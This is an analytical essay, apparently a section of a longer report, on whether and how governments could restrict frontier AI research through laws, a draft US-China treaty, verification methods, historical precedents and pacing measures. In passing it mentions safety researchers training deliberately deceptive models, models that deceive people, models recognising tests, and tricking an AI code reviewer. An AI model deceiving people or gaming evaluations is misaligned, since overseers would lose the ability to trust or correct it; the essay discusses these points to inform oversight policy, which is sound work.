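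Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to be deceptive so that they can test whether their methods detect it. Further training a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes about 4 × 10^18 operations at the usual six per weight per token. That is three hours on one chip, at a cost of about $6. The treaty would probably allow this study because it wouldn't make general AI more capable. But the Act's ban on systems that can deceive people has no obvious minimum size, so without an exemption the researchers would be committing a serious crime.

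The Act and the treaty reach opposite results on the efficient method and the deceptive model. The Act's test is what a particular system can do, while the treaty's is what new knowledge would let others build. The treaty's test is better for preventing superintelligence but worse for writing criminal law, because researchers often don't know what their results could be used for.

### What the limits would protect, and what they would cost

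Supporters' best argument for limiting research is that nobody can withdraw a method once thousands of people have read it, whereas a company can stop a training run and a government can seize chips. If a discovery made dangerous models cheap to train, every other measure in the strictest tier would become harder to apply.

Automated research also makes it harder for regulators to keep up. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a regulator that took 18 months to write its rules would fall behind by what used to be three years of progress. Models that could do most of the research would widen the gap further. Limits on automation would therefore help even people who want AI to advance, if they also want someone to check each step.

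Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up beneficial capabilities, possibly for decades. Their exceptions would preserve protein models and self-driving cars, but future medical discoveries may depend on general-purpose models such as Claude.

Suppose that new general models would save a million lives a year, and a ban delayed them by ten years. The delay would result in 10 million deaths. With 8 billion people at stake, the ban would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points. Scher and colleagues start from a risk of around 10 percent, so the ban would need to remove only a small part of it. A critic who puts the risk near zero sees nothing for the ban to reduce. No experiment can measure a difference of 0.125 points, so the calculation can't settle the argument, but it shows that the two sides disagree much more about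 the danger than about the value of medicine.

Opponents also fear losing safety research. Some think AI systems could soon work out how to align their successors, so a long halt would delay the solution as well as the danger. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too unreliable to trust with it, and that building stronger ones to help brings back the original risk. They would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had built up years of success. Some of that success could come from research on existing models, which the treaty would leave in use. It is uncertain whether methods that work on those models would also work on a superintelligence, and nobody could find out during the halt.

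The objection about vague crimes is the easiest to answer. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids, and a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence would be open to that challenge. Congress could reserve prison for people who knowingly break a specific order or hide a large training run, and use licences and fines for the rest. It could also protect safety researchers, such as the team with the $6 experiment, if they register a study beforehand, keep the model below a set size and do not release it.

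## Can limits on research be enforced, and have earlier limits on science worked?

A university team can test a more efficient training method for about $1,400 a run, on chips that no inspector would notice. The draft treaty would ban that research, so governments would need a way to detect it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods they might use but leaves open exactly which research they should ban. Aaron Scher was also the lead author of the treaty.

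### Whom inspectors would watch

Scher calls organisations and people "high-risk" if they are relatively likely to do banned research that matters, either because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the skills and resources. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. They could keep running existing models but would probably have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Inspectors would also have to look for secret government projects and academics or small groups who break the rules out of conviction.

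Much of this research needs little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, to learn which of its ideas work at scale, a secret team would eventually need a bigger cluster, which inspectors could find more easily.

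A ban would also discourage people from attempting frontier research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency would shrink to between 2 and 20 percent a year. Progress might slow by less, because the people who carried on could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

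### Finding secret projects

Eight of the methods are for finding or deterring undeclared projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first. Governments could offer them anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for their families. The SEC, the US securities regulator, gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Intelligence agencies could intercept the communications of known researchers and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, but they would have more trouble with a project they had never heard of. Secret weapons programmes leave many physical traces, while the only physical signs of AI research are chips and data centres, and the research needs relatively few chips.

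Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as they can at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Barnett points out that researchers could avoid this by moving to a country that refuses to cooperate. Inspectors with a warrant, perhaps from an international judge, could also search computers for the notes that most researchers keep. The Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No member has used that power, which suggests that governments may be just as reluctant to order searches for secret AI research.

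Police could run sting operations, such as offering researchers jobs on a fake secret project. National leaders could declare that taking part in a real secret project is a serious offence, even for someone following orders. Lie detectors are the least convincing method, since scientists have not established that they screen people reliably. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look, but it could also put innocent researchers under suspicion.

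### Checking known organisations

Inspectors would have more to work with at organisations that had declared themselves. Scher proposes 17 methods for checking these organisations and their chips.

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of all code | New training methods in a company's software | Someone may trick the reviewing AI or keep code from it |
| Full-time auditors | Banned projects in daily work | More intrusive than checking records |
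| Monitoring software on work devices, and secure offices without personal devices | Banned work by employees | Intrusive, and outside inspectors have not overseen such software before |
| Checks on chip design tools and chip factories | Banned improvements to AI chips | Useful only if the rules cover chip research |
| Signed statements from several employees | False claims of compliance | A highly competent violator could arrange them |
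| Registration of research plans | Accidental violations | Nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to |
| Review before publication | Banned findings, before they spread | Researchers could no longer work partly in public |
| Training for researchers | Ignorance of the rules | Supports the other methods but checks nothing |
| Records on request | Mismatches between a company's files and its products | Weaker evidence than auditors would provide |
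| Tests for unexplained gains in capability | Progress that declared work cannot explain | Misses secret models, and models may recognise tests |
| Review of methods used in training | A secret discovery, once someone uses it on monitored chips | Misses hidden data centres |
| Screening of what models read and write | AI systems doing banned research | Users can disguise the work, and nearly all chips need screening |
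| Review of training data | Banned improvements to the data | Hard to define, and the techniques are not ready |
| Classification of chip activity | Banned experiments | Lawful and banned experiments may look alike |
| Chips that run only approved models | Use of models capable of banned research | Similar copy-protection systems have a poor record |

Scher favours automated checks at known organisations because software could examine everything and send only suspicious cases to a person. This would protect trade secrets better than having human inspectors read every file, but if banned research were rare, most alarms would be false.

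The review of training methods looks especially useful because a secret team that discovered something on a small cluster would want to use it on a large one, and most large clusters would be under inspection. A government with its own hidden data centre could avoid this check, which is why Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem.

Interviews, whistleblower programmes and signed statements could start soon, unlike most of the chip methods. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression or to suppress lawful research. Monitoring every device a scientist uses at work carries much more of that risk than running a whistleblower hotline.

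### When AI systems do the research

Whistleblowers, interviews and stings work better when a secret project needs many people. If a project employs 200 researchers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If ten people could run the same project with AI systems doing the rest of the work, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. It might be even lower, because the organisers could choose the ten most loyal people.

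A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but Scher expects it to need only chips once AI systems are capable enough at research. Barnett likewise thinks that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. But governments could read everything an AI system wrote without the legal and moral objections to monitoring people that closely.

Scher's last three methods aim to stop the spread of models that can do AI research and the knowledge needed to build them. An agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research, but testers cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Companies could guard the model's weights, but they probably could not stop a determined state from stealing them. They could also guard their algorithms, but a valuable technique may be short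 enough for an employee to remember.

It may already be too late to keep AI models from doing any AI research. METR believes that AI's own contribution explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A treaty signed now would have to control models that already do part of the research.

### Four earlier limits on science

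In 1974, soon after biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than biologists had feared.

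Some researchers broke the rules. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the clones. The rules did not stop useful work, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982.

Some AI researchers have warned about the risks of their own work, as the biologists at Asilomar did. But those biologists mostly depended on public grants, had no products to sell and paused for less than a year, while AI developers have billions of dollars in revenue at stake. Asilomar is therefore better evidence for containment rules on risky AI experiments than for a long halt to frontier training.

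The second precedent concerns "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, partly to learn which natural strains to fear. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. This stopped 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause until officials wrote a stricter policy.

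The rules relied heavily on researchers to report their own results. In 2021, the NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed some of its grant to a laboratory in Wuhan, had not promptly reported that an altered coronavirus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH also maintained that the experiment fell outside its definition of restricted research, but critics disagreed. AI regulators could expect similar disputes, because the same experiment can both help defenders and create a danger. They would also have less financial leverage. Withholding grants might stop a university team, but private investors and customers pay for frontier models.

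By 2015, opposition to heritable genome editing, which changes genes that children will pass on, was close to an international norm. Scientists at a summit that year said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

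The norm against creating gene-edited babies survived He Jiankui's experiment, and no other scientist announced such a birth in the next six years. A norm limiting AI research has the same weakness, since a small team can break it even when almost everyone else accepts it, and colleagues who know may keep quiet. Other scientists could still decide not to repeat He's experiment, which produced three children, but if someone built a superintelligence, there might be no second chance to restore the norm.

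Nuclear physics is the main example of limiting research through secrecy. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. American journals began withholding sensitive papers in 1940. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

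Scarce materials probably did more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. They would still have needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make. Chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, but better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. No discovery has cut the material needed for a bomb sixfold in a year. This difference is the best argument for restricting AI algorithms, although the nuclear experience suggests that such secrets leak.

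### What American law allows

The First Amendment makes it especially difficult for the government to forbid publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin nevertheless stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it using unclassified sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

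Scher cites this "born secret" rule as a precedent for controlling dangerous ideas, but the case offers weak support for a similar rule on AI. In September 1979, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated such programs as weapons and required an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999, a three-judge appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. In 2000, another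 appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

A ban on publishing efficient training methods would therefore face a serious legal challenge. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that a particular method would soon cause grave harm, but the danger from an algorithm usually depends on what other people build with it years later. Scher also mentions the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications but doesn't stop a researcher from posting a method online without seeking a patent.

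A federal law that limited large training runs or dangerous experiments would be much easier to defend in court than one that restricted what scientists could discuss. Running 30,000 chips for 90 days is an activity, and the government already regulates laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. But courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects experiments, or whether model weights count as speech.

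### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA) recently asked, rather than legally ordered, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their cryptography research and leave it to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

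In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support.

Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people come to trust codes because they survive attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

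Her argument is convincing for cryptography because users can replace a broken code. Both companies now plan to move their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. Nobody can issue a replacement if someone publishes a cheap way to train dangerous models. Her point about borders applies to both kinds of research, though, because a request to two American companies doesn't restrict laboratories in other countries. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so an independent body should help decide what to keep secret.

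### How much time would limits buy?

A temporary limit may still be worthwhile if researchers use the time well. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can now study models that act on their own and sometimes deceive people. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

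Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

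The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that alignment, security and safety work is exempt, and that the company itself decides which work qualifies.

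Anthropic's delay of its next model from November to January is also hard for outsiders to check because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a securities filing carries legal risk, but it also makes the delay less of a new concession. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates, and a law could require such confirmation.

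The six-week delay seems to have little effect on the overall pace. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is a slowdown of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay, because Anthropic can use the time to improve its methods before the run starts. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

In the same group's modelling, waiting periods have a larger effect, provided that developers keep to them as AI takes over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

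| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These are medians or single results from an uncertain model. Even the longer wait would provide only about a third of the lower end of Amodei's "year or two".

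The gain is small because researchers keep using their previous model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each makes research 10 percent faster than the last. If the company must wait 60 days before using each new model, it is always one model behind, so its research runs about 9 percent slower. If each new model made research 50 percent faster, the same wait would slow it by a third. A waiting period therefore has more effect when AI does more of the research, which is also when regulators most need the time.

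The effect also depends on how many developers wait. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability in January, March and May. If only the first company waits six months, the second still reaches it in March, so the capability arrives two months later. If only the third waits, there is no delay. If all three wait, nobody reaches it until July. In a July 2026 letter, 1,224 employees of frontier companies said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the government to support tools for slowing the whole frontier.

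Anthropic's delay may still have hurt the company, since Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though funds that track a major index also had to buy the stock that day.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing progress. One reason is that developers could manipulate the measured loss, an objection Kaplan also raised. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that developers spend on AI research. Such a cap would restrict the experiments that continue during a delay like Anthropic's.

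If every American developer slowed down, Chinese developers would still be free to continue, but they might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The United States could therefore slow down somewhat without losing its lead, although limits on research itself would shrink that lead.

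Lifland doubts that this would be long enough. He expects that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and persuade China to negotiate a joint slowdown.

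## Could governments agree on such rules, at home and between countries?

American law can stop a training run in California but not in Shenzhen. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

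Developers might also try to avoid a licensing law by training their next models in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. American law would be hard to escape, though, because the US government controls exports of AI chips and can regulate American companies' work abroad.

Model weights cross borders much more easily, and anyone can download Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to respond to the July attack because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Rules that restrict only American models may therefore send users to foreign ones.

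Even so, a country that hosts most of the leading developers can reduce the risk a good deal without anyone else's agreement. All the main incidents of 2026 involved American models, so American rules on containment and monitoring would have helped whatever China did. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. This argument is convincing for monitoring, safe testing and shutdown mechanisms, which delay developers little, but much weaker for a long pause or a ban on superintelligence, because developers elsewhere would eventually pull ahead.

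### A two-country game

A simple game with invented numbers shows why agreement is difficult. Two equally advanced countries each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. A country that races alone gains an advantage worth 10, and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both restrain, 6 percent if one races and 10 percent if both race.

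| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −16, B: +4 |
| **A races** | A: +4, B: −16 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Country A does better by racing, whatever B does, since 4 is better than 0 and −10 is better than −16. B faces the same choice, so both race and each get −10, although both would prefer 0. Promising to restrain doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

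Verification can change this. If inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *d*, and catch it early enough that it gains nothing and incurs a penalty of 5, such as lost trade, then cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) − 5*d*, or 4 − 9*d*, on average. This falls below zero once *d* exceeds about 44 percent, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation. But without a penalty, cheating would be worthwhile at any detection rate below 100 percent, so inspections need some form of enforcement behind them.

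The result also depends on how dangerous governments think racing is. If both doubled their estimates, to 12 percent when one races and 20 percent when both do, racing alone would be worth −2 and neither would want to race first. Each would still race if it expected the other to, because racing would then be worth −20 and restraint −22. If the other country races with probability *p*, restraint is worth −22*p* and racing is worth −2 − 18*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is below one half. Inspections would then help mainly by reassuring each government that the other was holding back. A government that put the risk at zero would lose nothing by racing and would have no reason to sign a treaty.

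Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the AI race "is not a law of nature" but the result of companies' choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is right that people can change the incentives, but in the original game no country could improve its own position by stopping alone.

### The draft treaty as a political bargain

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would depend on the United States and China, the first members of its executive council. Both would have to agree to every council decision, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

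Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead under the treaty, which makes the deal harder for it to accept than the symmetrical game suggests. Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to them and might face sanctions.

Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the advanced chips but China claims it as its own territory. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors in under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

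Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and sketch one possible path in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
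3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment and governments prepare for the social effects of superintelligence.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. If a country gives advance notice of a training run, its rival is less likely to mistake the run for something worse, and neither country has to give up any chips.

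A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto inspections on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. The AI treaty should at least deny the accused country a vote. With only two council members, the accuser would then decide alone, but the yearly cap would limit abuse.

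The council also needs consensus to decide whether a country has broken the treaty. It could order a violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions, but it could not find either of its two most important members in violation without that member's consent. Each would therefore depend on its own intelligence agencies to judge whether the other was complying. The draft allows for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns.

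### How the verification compares with START

The draft borrows from the START treaties, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each country 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

| | START I | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What countries declare | Missiles, bombers and their locations | Every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s |
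| Checks from a distance | Satellites, shared data from missile tests | Satellites, power use and, later, devices in the chips |
| Inspections | Hundreds in the first few years | Continuing access to declared sites, plus challenge inspections |
| Who judges compliance | The two governments | A council that starts with two governments |
| Value of a small hidden stock | Very little | Possibly decisive |

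The last row matters most. Twenty hidden warheads would have added 0.3 percent to a country's permitted total and hardly changed the balance. But if superintelligence is as powerful as Scher and colleagues fear, one hidden data centre might be enough to win the race or to cause the catastrophe.

Missiles are also easier to count than chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. If 100,000 of them were in clusters of 10,000, they would occupy ten sites, which intelligence agencies could probably find. In groups of 16, they would be spread across 6,250 sites, which their owners would not even have to register.

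A country could also break an AI treaty much faster than it could build a new missile force. At the speed used earlier, 100,000 chips would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, and in that time the same chips could complete 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could give other governments a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, which would leave other governments only days to react to open cheating.

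START shows that rivals who distrust each other can accept inspections for years. But the inspections depended on the wider relationship between the two countries. Inspections under its successor, New START, stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Could enforcement start a war?

The draft allows "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, when there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, a government would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to publish its reasons and stop when the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

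An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could lead to war between nuclear powers, which might kill hundreds of millions of people. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These are not very reassuring, because neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A government whose own territory was under attack would also give little weight to a promise not to retaliate.

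The evidence might be wrong, too. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Under the draft, the country that attacks decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. The council reviews the decision afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

Defenders of the treaty can reply that a government convinced that a rival was about to cause human extinction might attack whether or not a treaty existed. The treaty would at least provide inspections and a series of milder steps first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt, medium if governments continue to regulate lightly, and high if the American government races for dominance or if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. These ratings are the researchers'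 own judgement, and the low one is too optimistic for this draft treaty, which also relies on a threat of sabotage.

If one country cheated, the other could impose a less dangerous penalty by resuming its own AI development. In the original game, a cheat who was caught would then get −10 instead of a penalty of 5, and inspectors would need to catch only about 29 percent of cheats to make cheating unattractive. Carrying out the threat would restart the race, so it would not protect anyone once deterrence had failed. But the threat would be far more believable than one to bomb a nuclear power. For countries that cannot make advanced chips, cutting off their supply of chips would usually be enough.

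Leaving the treaty would be nearly as difficult as breaking it. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a determined government might ignore these conditions.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

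Just before the UN General Assembly met in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

On September 22, President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also refused to "stifle growth". He compared people who warn of extinction to those who warn about climate change. He announced that federal documents would call AI "super intelligence", which would make any American law against superintelligence confusing to write.

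Trump left room for enforcement at home. In the longer extract in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he says that the Justice Department would watch the technology and that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to". Secretary of State Marco Rubio has also argued that the country must not fall behind but should keep the ability to intervene, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Trump objects to slowing the industry and to sharing control with other countries, but in June his administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

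The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for the kind of international safeguards Trump had rejected. Sam Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to build biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. These requests are much more modest than the draft treaty, and none would cap training or research.

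Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global institutions. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices.

China supports international rules in principle. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The United States and China had been discussing a communication channel for AI concerns, which is an early step on Scher's path. In 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

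China's published rules also bind its developers at home. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules are mostly about content. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards body published in September 2025, addresses loss of human control, but it is guidance, not binding law. In a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further and recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the option to shut systems down. People from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei contributed, but the report does not represent any government's position.

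China's support for open-source models conflicts with these aims. Fu urged countries to promote such models and warned against exclusive technology blocs. Open weights give poorer countries access that no American company can withdraw, but they also make a shutdown order impossible to enforce. A treaty would have to specify which models are too dangerous to release, and China might see a limit on release as a way to protect American companies.

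**The EU** already has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including those that foreign companies sell there. France convened the Security Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the need for AI rules with the need to regulate atomic energy. Europe has few leading developers, but the Dutch company ASML gives it a strong position in any agreement about chips.

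**The UK** wants a single set of global standards. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. However, the government rejected calls for a mandatory shutdown switch at home in the same month as his statement.

### Congress and a reluctant president

American voters are more worried than their president. In the September 2026 Politico poll, six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Klaassen and Frazier note that half also wanted development to pause. But the poll followed a summer of alarming incidents, and people can support a pause in a survey without thinking about what they would have to give up. The poll is good evidence that voters are concerned, but weak evidence that they would accept the draft treaty's restrictions.

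The industry spent heavily to influence Congress. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger rules. Before the election, Sanders complained that AI companies were exploiting a "corrupt campaign finance system", according to Common Dreams.

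Despite the campaign spending, most of the industry did not get the result it wanted. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, but AI did not seem to decide many races. The new majority is therefore freer to act on AI, but it has no clear instruction from voters.

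Bills that the current Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic committee chairs can then hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's approval. A new law needs either his signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats could not reach those numbers without many Republicans.

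The bills most likely to become law are those that build on what the administration already does. The White House has reviewed models before release and told developers to hire outside auditors, so Trump could present a law on testing or audits as his own policy. The AI Kill Switch Act and the draft SAFE AI Act each have a Republican sponsor. Congress could also attach a narrow measure to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Sanders and Casar wanted their superintelligence ban to be a top priority for a Democratic Congress, but Trump would almost certainly veto it.

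A treaty is even less likely, because only the president can conclude one and two-thirds of the senators voting would normally have to approve it. Congress can pay for verification research and inspectors in the meantime, but it cannot make Trump negotiate. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then by the time his term ends in January 2029, reaching today's capabilities will take about one forty-fifth of the computing power it takes now, and inspectors would have to find far smaller clusters.
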